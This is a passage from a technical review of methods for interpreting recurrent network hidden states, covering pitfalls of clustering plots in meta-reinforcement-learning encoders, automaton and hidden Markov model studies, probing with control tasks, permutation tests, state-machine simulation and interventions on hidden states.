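Li and colleagues took saved policies from many Ant-Dir tasks and ran them in each test task. They then encoded the resulting trajectories and plotted the embeddings, coloured by test task. An encoder that identified only the policy would have produced mixed colours.

FOCAL's tasks looked better separated than UNICORN's, but FOCAL's return in the matching test was 173, compared with 236 for UNICORN. A version of UNICORN trained without FOCAL's loss had less distinct clusters than the full version, but its return of 200 was still higher than FOCAL's.

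The plot combined each task with each policy, so the policy alone cannot explain FOCAL's clusters. The encoder had learned to distinguish the tasks, perhaps because its training data ranged from random to expert behaviour. Zhou and colleagues' data came only from experts, which may be why FOCAL's plot looked mixed in their study.

Li and colleagues speculate that FOCAL separates tasks "blindly" and misses what similar tasks have in common. FOCAL's loss supports this idea because the penalty for two different tasks depends only on the distance between their vectors. The loss therefore pushes apart tasks whose directions differ by 10 degrees just as strongly as tasks with opposite directions. An agent that has to run at 45 degrees would benefit if that task's vector lay between those for 40 and 50 degrees. Wide gaps between the known tasks make a t-SNE plot look convincing, but they do not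 help with this.

Some separation seems useful. In Ant-Dir, UNICORN's return rose as Li and colleagues increased the weight of FOCAL's loss, then fell when the weight became too large.

The MetaSTAR paper contains a milder mismatch between clusters and returns. It presents MetaSTAR's clusters as the clearest in Hopper-Param, where a one-legged robot's physical properties vary between tasks, but with stored context MetaSTAR's return was 276, below CORRO's 300 and UNICORN's 296. The standard deviations were between 24 and 29, so the ranking is uncertain, but the clearer clusters did not come with a visibly higher return.

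Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues report a more striking case without relying on a plot. They trained linear and nonlinear regressions to predict the true target direction from z. In Humanoid-Dir, where a simulated human has to move in a given direction, the vectors of a method called OfflinePEARL gave the largest error. It was 1.36 radians for both regressions, as would happen if both predicted the same direction every time. For ER-TRL the errors were 0.85 and 0.82 radians. Yet OfflinePEARL had the best returns with self-collected context, reaching 67 per cent of an expert's return on familiar tasks, compared with 61 per cent for ER-TRL. Part of the return may reward staying upright, which does not require knowing the direction.

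### Separation as a training objective

When the encoder's loss pushes tasks apart, separation between the training tasks in a plot largely confirms that the training worked. FOCAL uses such a loss, and ER-TRL, UNICORN and MetaSTAR include versions of it. CORRO's contrastive loss has a similar effect, and a supervised version of UNICORN trains the encoder directly to classify the tasks.

Unseen tasks are a better test because the loss was never applied to them. But if each new task's context comes from an agent trained on that task, the confounder remains. GENTLE's plot avoids both problems because its loss has no term that pushes tasks apart and the plotted context comes from the agent's own exploration in unseen tasks. Training does, however, use task identities to group transitions.

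The MetaSTAR paper cites its clusters as evidence that z does not depend on the behaviour policy. Colouring by task cannot show this when separate agents collected each task's data.

According to a theorem in the paper, if a certain prediction error is at most ε, the distributions of z under two behaviour policies differ by less than √(2ε) in total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. But the training loss replaces any error below 1 with 1, so reducing the error further does not lower the loss. At ε = 1 the bound is 1.41, which is above the maximum possible distance, so it does not limit how much the distributions can differ.

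The paper also reports a more useful analysis, which compares the distances between the tasks' vectors with the differences between their target speeds. Tasks with similar target speeds lie closer together in MetaSTAR's latent space. This comparison tests the arrangement of the tasks, which a t-SNE plot can distort, but it doesn't rule out that z encodes the agent's actual speed.

### Separating the label from its rivals

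The easiest check is to recolour the same points by other variables, as Schlegel and colleagues did with the previous action. Good candidates are the latest observation, the last reward, the agent's speed, the time step and the policy that collected the data. A variable is unlikely to explain the clusters if the points separate by the label but not by that variable. If they separate equally well by both, the researcher needs data in which the two vary independently.

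For tasks and policies, this means running every policy in every task, as Li and colleagues did. Besides plotting the result, the researcher can measure how much each factor matters. Let z_ij be the average vector for task i under policy j, and m the overall mean. The task effect t_i is the mean for task i minus m, the policy effect p_j is the mean for policy j minus m, and e_ij is whatever remains. With every combination weighted equally,

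average |z_ij - m|² = average |t_i|² + average |p_j|² + average |e_ij|²

In the north-south example, if each policy were run on both tasks, the output of the encoder that returns a would vary only with the policy, while the output of the encoder that returns ra would vary only with the task. For a real encoder, it would be a warning if the policy explained a large share of the variation, even if the tasks looked separate in the plot.

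If crossed recordings exist but are unbalanced, the researcher can draw equal numbers from each combination. With 1,000 episodes and q = 0.9, the combinations contain 450, 50, 50 and 450 episodes, so a balanced sample has only 200, 50 from each. If a combination is missing, reweighting cannot replace it, so the researcher has to collect new data.

The researcher could also hold recent inputs fixed. In Ring World, this could mean selecting moments when the agent's last three moves were clockwise and its last three observations were 0. The agent could then be in any of seven states. A network that remembered only those three steps would have nearly the same hidden state in all seven, so colours that separated in the plot would show that it retained older information. Selecting moments this way also guards against the grouping by recent input that appears in untrained networks.

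For tasks that differ only in their rewards, a researcher using a simulator can make an even stricter comparison by replaying the same sequence of actions in every task, from the same starting state and with the same random seed. The states and actions are then identical, so only the rewards can separate the vectors. If the tasks differ in their dynamics, the states will diverge, but only because of the task.

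Finally, the plot should include context from policies that did not supply the training data, especially the one that will collect context once the agent is deployed. With PCA, the researcher can fit the axes to the stored data and project the new vectors onto the same plane. If each task's new points land near its old ones, the encoder responds to the task in a similar way under the new policy. If the points cluster by policy instead, the original clusters probably reflected how the data were collected.

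## How well hidden states match known automata and hidden Markov models

When a known automaton generates the data, the researcher knows the true state after every symbol and can measure how well the hidden states match it. A trained network's hidden states usually separate by true state, but they often form more clusters than the automaton has states. In networks trained to imitate hidden Markov models, which change state at random, hidden states can form clusters in places where the network would not settle.

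### The clustering hypothesis on 1,350 networks

According to the clustering hypothesis, hidden states that mean the same thing for the task lie together in the latent space. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes a strict version for regular languages (those a finite automaton can recognise), in which the clusters correspond to the states of the smallest automaton for the language.

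Muškardin and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 59 regular languages. They generated 54 from random automata with up to 12 states and took five from earlier work, including three of the Tomita grammars, a standard set of seven small languages. For each language they trained LSTMs, GRUs and two kinds of Elman network, one with tanh and one with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They trained two copies of each network type at each of three sizes, for a total of 1,416 networks, of which 1,350 reached at least 80 per cent accuracy.

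Each network learned from 50,000 words of up to 15 symbols. Another 2,000 words produced about 10,000 different hidden states. The researchers ran the smallest automaton in parallel and labelled each hidden state with the automaton's state. They then grouped the hidden states by several methods and checked whether each group contained only one true state.

Their ambiguity score measures how mixed a group is. If cluster k contains n_k hidden states, and n_qk of them belong to the true state q, then

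amb(k) = -Σ_q (n_qk / n_k) log_|Q| (n_qk / n_k)

where |Q| is the number of states in the automaton. This is the entropy of the labels in the cluster, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With a four-state automaton, a cluster with a single true state scores 0, a 90/10 mixture of two states scores 0.23, an even mixture of two scores 0.5, and an even mixture of all four scores 1.

A plain average over clusters can hide a large mixed cluster among many small pure ones. With one setting of DBSCAN, a method that groups points in dense regions, the plain average was 0.002. When the researchers weighted each cluster by its number of points, the average was 0.179. The weighted score is therefore the better guide:

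| Method | Average number of groups | Networks with a score of 0 | Mean weighted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 91% | 0.004 |
| LDA | 8 | 74% | 0.009 |
| k-means, one cluster per true state | 8.5 | 4% | 0.395 |
| k-means, two per true state | 16 | 15% | 0.200 |
| k-means, four per true state | 33 | 32% | 0.068 |
| k-means, eight per true state | 67 | 58% | 0.018 |
| Mean shift, narrowest setting | 391 | 99% | 0.005 |

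The researchers scored logistic regression and LDA on the same labelled hidden states they had used to fit them, but there were so many more states than dimensions that chance is unlikely to explain the result. Both methods draw flat boundaries, so when logistic regression succeeded and LDA failed, the true states were linearly separable and LDA had not found the boundary. The 91 per cent is therefore the better estimate of how often the states are linearly separable. Many of these networks were not perfectly accurate.

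### Why k-means needs so many clusters

K-means uses no labels; it places k centres and assigns each hidden state to the nearest one. The strict version of the hypothesis predicts a score of 0 with one centre per true state, but only 49 of the 1,350 networks scored 0. Results were better with more centres, which Muškardin and colleagues take as a sign that networks learn more states than they need.

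The shape of the classes could produce the same pattern. Suppose the hidden states of two classes form two parallel strips, each 10 units long and 1 unit apart. K-means places centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. With two centres, giving each strip its own centre leaves an average of 10²/12 = 8.3. Cutting both strips in half and placing one centre midway between the strips in each half lowers the average to 5²/12 + 0.5² = 2.3, but both clusters then contain the two classes in equal parts. Separate centres for each strip give a lower average only when there are more than ten centres in total. With 16 centres, eight per class, every cluster would be pure, even though neither strip has a gap.

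The figures for eight clusters per state therefore show that classes mostly occupy separate regions, but not how many distinct clusters the network forms. Some networks also failed to separate the classes well. The worst had a weighted ambiguity of 0.67, so most of its clusters must have been badly mixed even with eight per state. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that safety-critical applications cannot rely on the clustering hypothesis alone.

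GRUs had the lowest ambiguity of the network types, and at least three-quarters of them scored 0 with eight clusters per state. Elman networks with ReLU had the highest, perhaps because ReLU activations have no upper limit, whereas tanh units can settle near -1 or 1.

### Near-perfect clusterings that group almost nothing

Mean shift, which finds peaks in the density of the points, has the best score in the table. Its bandwidth setting determines how large a neighbourhood counts as one peak. At the bandwidth suggested by the software, mean shift usually put all of a network's hidden states in one cluster, and the mean weighted ambiguity was 0.88. At an eighth of that bandwidth, the weighted ambiguity was 0 for 99 per cent of the networks.

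Much of that success is trivial, because a cluster of one point always has an ambiguity of 0. To save time, the researchers ran mean shift on only about 2,500 hidden states per network, and at the narrowest setting it found up to about 1,500 clusters, or fewer than two points per cluster on average. Putting every hidden state in its own cluster would give a perfect score for any network, trained or not, so an ambiguity score means little without the number of clusters.

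The perfect scores are more informative in a second experiment, in which the researchers started with hand-set weights plus noise and trained the networks to perfect accuracy. Mean shift scored 0 for 93 of these 95 networks with an average of only 25 clusters, or about 100 points per cluster. The automata averaged seven states, so there were between three and four clusters per state. The starting weights probably helped keep the number of clusters low, since hand-set networks form compact clusters before any training.

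### Ambiguity, accuracy and more complex languages

During training, clusters became less ambiguous as accuracy rose. In the runs that Muškardin and colleagues plotted, the rank correlation between ambiguity and accuracy was -0.87 for an Elman network, -0.96 for an LSTM and -0.90 for a GRU. This change matters because untrained networks already form clusters by recent input, and the figures for the 1,350 networks include no untrained baseline. When a network stayed accurate on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, its clusters stayed as unambiguous as on short strings. Checking accuracy at the plotted length is therefore a sensible precaution against the merging that Zeng, Goodman and Smyth saw.

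The same group later extended the study to context-free languages, which allow nesting of unlimited depth, and found that clustering accuracy dropped substantially. This may be because the number of cases a network must distinguish grows with the length of the string. In the mirrored strings of Tiňo and colleagues' recursive language, there are 2,046 possible first halves of one to ten symbols, and each requires a different continuation. Each additional symbol roughly doubles the number. No fixed set of clusters is enough for the whole language, and a network may instead store the sequence in a graded form that has no clear gaps.

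### One true state, several clusters

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, provide better evidence that networks split true states into several clusters, because the clusters in their networks are compact and easy to count. They trained Elman networks with 20 tanh units and added random noise to each unit's input in proportion to the unit's previous activation. This noise changes a unit's output a lot near zero, where tanh is steep, but has little effect near -1 or 1, where tanh is flat, so training pushes the active units to these extremes. A penalty on large weights keeps the other units' activations near zero.

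One network learned the third Tomita grammar, in which an odd-length run of a's must not be followed by an odd-length run of b's. Its PCA plot shows eight clusters. Only four of the 20 units were active, and each cluster corresponds to one pattern of values near -1 and 1. The clusters were so tight that Oliva and Lago-Fernández added noise to the plotted points to make them visible.

From any point in a cluster, the same symbol always led to the same next cluster. A cluster without this property cannot be a state of a deterministic automaton. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* calls this failure a non-determinism conflict and notes that it usually arises when researchers build automata from clusters.

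The smallest automaton for this grammar has five states. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández merged clusters that behave identically on all future input, the eight clusters reduced to those five states. Three of the clusters had represented one state, and two had represented another. A plot coloured by true state would therefore show one colour in three places, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the network did not treat them as the same state.

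Another network added two numbers in base 4, digit by digit, and its plot shows 14 clusters. The smallest automaton for this task has two states if a state only needs to store the carry (0 or 1), and eight if it must also identify the current output digit (four digits times two carries). Fourteen is the number of combinations of incoming carry (0 or 1) and sum of the two input digits (0 to 6), so the network may have been separating combinations that give the same output digit and carry, such as 1 + 3 with no incoming carry and 1 + 2 with one.

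The weights show that only one of the six active units feeds back into the recurrent layer, so it presumably holds the carry. The other five help produce the current digit and don't affect the next step. A plot doesn't show this difference, because all 14 clusters look equally real.

These networks were trained in an unusual way, with added noise, and reached 100 per cent accuracy. Without the noise, a typical unit's activation ranged over the whole interval from -1 to 1, so ordinary networks will probably produce less distinct clusters.

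### Why training leaves duplicate states

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how such duplicates arise. They trained a 100-unit recurrent network to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, using all sequences of up to ten symbols. After each pass through the data they extracted an automaton, counting hidden states as the same state if they coincided.

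At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training sequence, so the network had in effect memorised the answers. When the training error reached zero, branches began to merge until the number of states became finite. At that point the network also became accurate on much longer sequences, up to the 10,000 symbols tested. In all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged, both states led to the same future outputs. But the final automaton still had far more than the two states the task requires.

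The explanation begins with continuity. Suppose two histories require the same outputs and have nearby hidden states, but the network gives the right output for only one of them. Moving the other hidden state closer also moves its output towards the right answer, so gradient descent can pull the two together. In a simplified model of two such histories, van Rossem and Saxe find that they merge if they agree on all future outputs and roughly

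C < N × G^(n - m)

N is the number of continuations in the training data, m the length of the shorter history, and n the length of the shortest continuation. G is the factor by which the starting weights shrink distances at each step, and C is an unknown constant. The smallest n is 0, so with G = 0.5 the right-hand side doubles with every symbol added to the shorter history. The hidden states of long histories therefore merge readily, while short histories may keep separate states even when they mean the same thing. As expected, merging in the experiment began only above a certain length. Some longer pairs also stayed separate, perhaps because their hidden states never came close to each other during training.

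Two equally accurate networks could also have different numbers of clusters because one trained for longer. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extracted faithful automata from networks trained on all seven Tomita grammars. When they kept training a network that was already perfectly accurate, they needed less data to extract a good automaton from it. They suggest that hidden states for the same true state continue to converge after accuracy stops changing.

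### Clusters without attractors

An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which a system returns after a small disturbance. The clusters that Oliva and Lago-Fernández found behave much like attractors. When the researchers moved the hidden state away from a cluster and continued the input, the state reached the centre of the correct next cluster within a few steps. The networks also stayed accurate on strings of a million symbols after training on strings of at most 100.

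Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, describe clusters of a different kind. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states at random, and its current state determines the probability of emitting each symbol. The simplest model they used has two states, each of which nearly always emits its own symbol, and a 5 per cent chance of switching states at each step. They trained recurrent networks of up to 200 ReLU units to turn random Gaussian input into sequences with the same statistics as the hidden Markov models' output.

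In the PCA plot, the hidden states gather in two regions, each dominated by one output symbol. When Torre and colleagues switched off the input, the network settled at a single fixed point from every starting position they tried. This is evidence against the natural reading of the plot, that the network has an attractor for each state of the model and noise occasionally moves it from one to the other. With the input on, the hidden state travelled round a closed loop in one direction, slowly through the two regions and quickly between them. The size of the loop grew in proportion to the variance of the noise.

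A scatter plot makes slow regions look like clusters because it has one point per time step. If the hidden state moves around a loop at 0.1 units per step in one part and 1 unit per step in another, the slow part gets ten times as many points per unit length. A dense patch shows that the network spends many steps in that region, but it could come from either an attractor or slow movement.

Torre and colleagues traced the switching to two groups of three units, which they call kick neurons. These units are silent while the hidden state is in a slow region, where larger groups of units accumulate the random input. When the accumulated input activates a kick group, the hidden state moves rapidly to the other region. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the network in its current region.

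The number of slow regions also did not match the number of states. When the researchers trained networks on chains of three, four or five states, the loops gained no additional slow regions, so counting clusters would give two even for a network that imitates a five-state model. The networks instead reproduced the finer differences in output probability by changing how the output layer mapped positions on the loop to outputs.

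The colours would not correct the mistake, because they show which symbol the network is most likely to emit at that moment. The network generates its own sequence from noise, so there is no true state to use as a label. In the five-state chain, the middle state emits the first and third symbols equally often and so has no colour of its own. Other structures did produce more regions. For a model with three fully connected states, the network formed several loops that linked different pairs of slow regions.

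### Belief states that fill a shape

A network that predicts the output of a hidden Markov model has to infer the model's current state from the symbols it has seen, so its hidden states should follow the belief state, as in the Tiger task. In that task, an ideal agent had only five possible beliefs, but in other tasks it can have infinitely many.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained several kinds of network, including plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, on one such process, Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal inside it. The researchers used linear regression to find the map from the network's activations to the triangle that best matched the correct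 beliefs. The mapped LSTM activations reproduced the fractal. Across all pairs of beliefs, the angles between the mapped beliefs matched the correct angles with an R² of at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

Like LDA, the regression uses the ground-truth values to choose the projection, but when Riechers and colleagues fitted the same kind of map to untrained networks, the match was poor. This is good evidence that training produced the arrangement. A researcher who expected three clusters, one for each hidden state of the Markov model, would have judged this network a failure, although the network's own hidden states encode the beliefs almost exactly.

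### From small formal tasks to larger ones

These experiments support a modest form of the clustering hypothesis. If a small automaton generates the data and the network has learned it well, each true state usually has its own region or regions in the latent space. The evidence comes mostly from networks with no more than a few hundred units, trained on data with a handful of symbols and noiseless labels. An agent that receives images, or a network that tracks a continuous quantity, may have no finite set of true states to recover. Van Rossem and Saxe caution that an automaton may describe a network incompletely when the data are complex or continuous.

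The evidence from larger models concerns transformers and belief states, so it is more relevant to whether states can be read linearly than to whether they form clusters. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested language models, but only on artificial sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes could read the belief states from the models' activations, including those of Qwen3.5-9B (about nine billion parameters). For most of the processes, the probes did better on the original sequences than on sequences that preserved only short-range correlations, so the activations contained more than a summary of the last few symbols.

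*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides an eight-state variable in ordinary-looking text. A model trained on this text tracked an ideal observer's beliefs on new documents. R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that was trained on the eight states equally often but had not learned how one state leads to the next. Either model can identify the active state after enough text from that state, so most of the match required only recognising the current state.

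With natural text, the true states are unknown. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes that might represent beliefs, and found 13 candidates. Unrelated features can form such a shape by chance, so the study checked whether a point's position within the shape predicted anything that no single feature did. Three candidates passed this test for points near the corners and four for points in the interior. The paper describes these results as preliminary evidence.

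## Tests that go beyond the plot

Different claims about a network need different measurements of its full hidden states. Distances and neighbours can show that classes lie apart in the latent space, and a probe can show that the label can be read from the hidden states. To show that a network computes in the same way as an ideal agent, a researcher has to match the two step by step. To show that the network uses the label, the researcher has to alter the hidden state and see whether the behaviour changes.

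### Distances and neighbours in the latent space

A researcher can compute the silhouette score and the nearest-neighbour score on the full hidden states, treating the ground-truth classes as clusters. Any gap between classes that the projection added then has no effect on the scores.

The silhouette score compares distances within a class with distances to the nearest other class, so variation unrelated to the label can lower it. Suppose the means of two classes are 4 apart in a 64-dimensional latent space, and the states of each class scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The typical distance is √128 = 11.3 within a class and √144 = 12 between classes, so the score is only about 0.06. Yet a flat boundary halfway between the means puts 98 per cent of the states on the correct side. With 256 dimensions and the same gap and scatter, the score drops to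 0.015, although the boundary is just as accurate. A low score therefore doesn't show that the states lack information about the label, and the score is a poor way to rank networks of different sizes.

The nearest-neighbour score is the share of hidden states whose nearest neighbour has the same label. It works better when a class forms several clusters. The neighbour should come from another episode, because successive states of one episode are usually close whatever their labels. When Hawes and Nolan used nearest neighbours to predict an agent's position on a track, they took a similar precaution by scoring the predictions on fresh simulations. However, they found the neighbours using principal components, so their result applies to those components and not to the full hidden state.

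### Shuffling labels between episodes

Researchers need to compare each of these scores with chance. A permutation test shuffles the labels many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled labellings that score at least as high as the real one. When the label stays constant within an episode, the researcher has to shuffle it between whole episodes.

Suppose a plot shows six episodes of 500 steps each, three from task A and three from task B. There are 20 ways to choose which three episodes to label A. Swapping the names A and B doesn't change how well the two groups separate, so the 20 labellings form ten pairs with equal scores. Even if the real labelling has the highest score, its swapped version has the same score, so a permutation test on whole episodes can't give a p-value below 2/20 = 0.1. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, however clearly the tasks separate in the plot.

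| Episodes, split equally | Labellings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 924 | 0.002 |

Two episodes of A and four of B can be labelled in 15 ways. Swapping A and B would change the group sizes, so it doesn't produce a second labelling with the same score, and the minimum p-value is 1/15, or about 0.067. With ten episodes of each there are 184,756 labellings, and drawing a random sample of them is easier. If k of N random labellings score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1) / (N + 1).

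Shuffling the labels of the 3,000 points individually would hide how few episodes there are. If each of the six episodes forms its own cluster for a reason unrelated to the task, the real labels still give each cluster a single colour, while individual shuffling mixes the colours within all six. With a nearest-neighbour score that includes neighbours from the same episode, 999 shuffles would then give a p-value of 0.001 even if the hidden states contained nothing about the task.

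A small p-value does not rule out a confounder, such as a different policy for each task. If every policy was recorded on every task, the researcher can rule out policy as a confounder by shuffling task labels only among episodes from the same policy.

Testing more labels also makes false positives more likely. Someone who tests 200 unrelated labels at a threshold of 0.05 should expect about ten to pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this by correlating the principal components of every layer of a randomly initialised BERT with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Without a correction for the number of tests, some of the correlations count as significant.

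### Probes and what to compare them with

High accuracy on unseen episodes shows that a probe can predict the label from the hidden state. The probe may still rely on something simpler than the task variable, such as the latest input, and a powerful probe can memorise which label goes with which input.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how accurately a probe can predict labels by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read a sentence in both directions. For a control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 parts of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the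 real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Hidden states | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Nonlinear, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | Nonlinear, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

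The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real labels and more than 21 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise. Shrinking the probe reliably prevented this, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not.

The bottom two rows complicate the comparison with an untrained baseline, because two probes can be about equally accurate for different reasons. Judged by accuracy alone, training added almost nothing to the second layer. But the probes differed in selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang argue from this that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, while the trained network offered something more general.

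Later work has questioned what selectivity measures. The control task gives a word the same label every time it appears, even a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solution to such a task is pure memorisation, so the task is a poor stand-in for a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74 per cent on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe, although the paper's other experiments had shown the opposite. The paper disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The objection seems right, because hidden states that identify the word already contain most of what the control task requires.

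*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure penalises probes that need a lot of data or capacity. Control tasks are still useful as a warning. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for an object's colour looked successful on six language models, but control probes did as well or better on all six. On one model, the real probe scored 0.82 and the control probe scored 0.88.

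For a recurrent network, the last few inputs can take the place of the word. With binary inputs, the researcher could assign a random label to each of the eight possible strings of the last three bits. Time steps may need their own control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a language model's hidden state into another run will succeed. Insertion succeeds more often with states from early positions. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, so position alone cannot explain their success. The average margin was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1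 is perfect.

A probe's lead over a control means little without the control's spread. If the probe scores 80 per cent and the control averages 60, the lead is impressive when the control varies by 3 points between runs but unremarkable when it varies by 12. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares two controls, random labels and random directions, and finds that they differ more in spread than in mean.

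Random labels also cannot reveal a shortcut through the inputs, because they break the relation between the inputs and the labels too. As with untrained networks, the remedy is to predict the label from the recent inputs alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with short strings of characters from the text, and *Excess Separability* (2026) requires the strongest classifier that can be built from surface features.

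When a label has a confounder, high selectivity does not establish that the network encodes the property, because a probe that reads only the confounder can be just as selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, is therefore too strong for such cases when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. *Excess Separability* notes that a failed probe shows only that the label is not linearly readable at the place where the researcher looked.

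### State-machine simulation

Every probe for an ideal agent's beliefs could succeed on a network that only records its inputs, because the beliefs can be computed from those inputs. State-machine simulation, which Mikulik and colleagues adapted from theoretical computer science, is a stricter test. It treats the network and the ideal agent as machines, each with a rule for updating its state and a rule for producing outputs.

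Machine M simulates machine N if some map φ assigns a state of M to every state of N and two conditions hold. Whenever an input takes N from one state to another, it must also take M between the corresponding states. The two machines must also give the same output from corresponding states. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Neural networks have continuous states, so the test is approximate:

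1. Run both machines on the same input sequences and store both states at every step.
2. Train a map from the network's states to the ideal agent's states.
3. Measure the state dissimilarity, which is the mean squared error between the mapped states and those the ideal agent actually reached. The ideal agent's states follow its own update rule, so if the error is small at every step, the mapped states approximately follow that rule too.
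4. Feed the mapped states into the ideal agent's output rule, and measure how far the results differ from the network's own outputs.
5. Train a second map from the ideal agent's states to the network's, and repeat steps 3 and 4 in that direction.

Coin tosses show why both directions of the mapping between network and ideal agent matter. To predict a coin of unknown bias, an ideal agent needs only the counts, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same state. Suppose the network also records the order, with a unit at +1 after the first sequence and -1 after the second. Both network states can be mapped to the agent's state, "two heads, one tail", but that one state can't be mapped back to both. The best single estimate for the unit is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 and which the network may not have learned to process.

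Mikulik and colleagues tested LSTM agents on ten prediction tasks, including some with coin-like and Gaussian data, and on four two-armed bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and each result combines ten training runs. They measured output dissimilarity by the Kullback-Leibler divergence for predictions and by the difference in reward for bandits. They rescaled the states beforehand, which matters because mean squared error depends on scale.

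The trained agents behaved almost exactly like the ideal ones. Mapping their hidden states to the ideal agents' states gave low dissimilarity in both states and outputs. Mapping in the reverse direction often gave noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep distinctions an ideal agent would drop, as in the coin example. The paper's title, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, is therefore somewhat stronger than its results.

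Kuo and colleagues extended the comparison to six classes of task. One agent learned from reward alone. The other had the same layers, but its recurrent part learned by predicting the next observation and reward.

| Task | What the ideal agent tracks | Return of the reward-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Pulls and wins for each lever | Near-optimal |
| Bandit with changing levers | Probability of each lever's current state | Near-optimal |
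| Tiger stays behind one door | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Near-optimal |
| Tiger changes doors | The same, allowing for moves | Near-optimal only with the more accurate signals |
| Bandit with an informative lever | Probability that each of ten levers is the best | Below optimal |
| Cart with a hidden goal | Probability that the goal is on the right | Near-optimal |

The predictive agent came close to the optimal return in every task. Its bottleneck, the small layer before the action, matched the ideal beliefs better than the reward-only agent's, especially when mapping from beliefs to network states. In the task with changing levers, both bottlenecks reproduced the ideal outputs about equally well, but the reward-only agent's states were further from the ideal beliefs. An agent can therefore act almost optimally using a representation that differs from the ideal one.

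The reward-only agent's use of the informative lever is an example of both kinds of failure. This lever gives a smaller reward than the others, but the size of its reward identifies the one that gives 5 instead of 1. The agent learned to pull the informative lever first but then did not use the information consistently.

Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these cases. Alver and Precup compared a recurrent agent with a second agent whose memory they reset between episodes, but they told the second agent the task after the first episode. Both agents averaged 9.5 rewards in ten pulls, and Alver and Precup concluded that the recurrent agent's activity serves as a belief about the task. The result shows that the recurrent agent carries enough information from pull to pull to earn this score, but an agent that stored its entire history would score the same.

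The reverse map is necessary because, in both studies, untrained recurrent layers could score well on state dissimilarity when mapped to the ideal states. A large random network tends to give every history its own hidden state, so a powerful enough map can match each state to its belief.

The evidence that a closer match to the ideal beliefs helps the agent is weaker. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on the moving tiger with signals that were 70 per cent accurate and tested them at 80 per cent. The predictive agent averaged -16 and the reward-only agent -26. But the reward-only agent had not reached the optimal return in the training task either, so its lower score may reflect weaker learning in general.

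### Changing the hidden state

The remaining claim is that the network uses the label. Let w be a vector of length 1 along the label's direction, for instance from the mean of class A to the mean of class B. The researcher can remove that direction from the hidden state,

h' = h - (h · w) w

or move the state along it,

h' = h + c w

and then let the network continue. If c equals the distance between the class means, the move should turn a typical A state into something like a B state. In an LSTM the cell state needs the same treatment, because otherwise the next step can restore from the cell what the researcher took out of the output vector.

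Hawes and Nolan ran such an experiment on the agents that had to stop at a reward zone on a track. The main agent had 512 recurrent units. At every time step, they converted the hidden state to principal components, fixed the first two at chosen values, and converted the result back. They then passed the altered state to both the output layers and the next recurrent step.

In one experiment, components of the agent's hidden state were fixed at values that normally correspond to particular places on the track. When the values matched places far from the reward zone, the agent never stopped. When they matched places in or just before the zone, it stopped all along the track. Even a cue marking the zone made the agent stop only if the fixed values corresponded to a place near the zone. This is much stronger evidence than a loop coloured by location, because the agent acted as if it were at the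 place that matched the fixed values.

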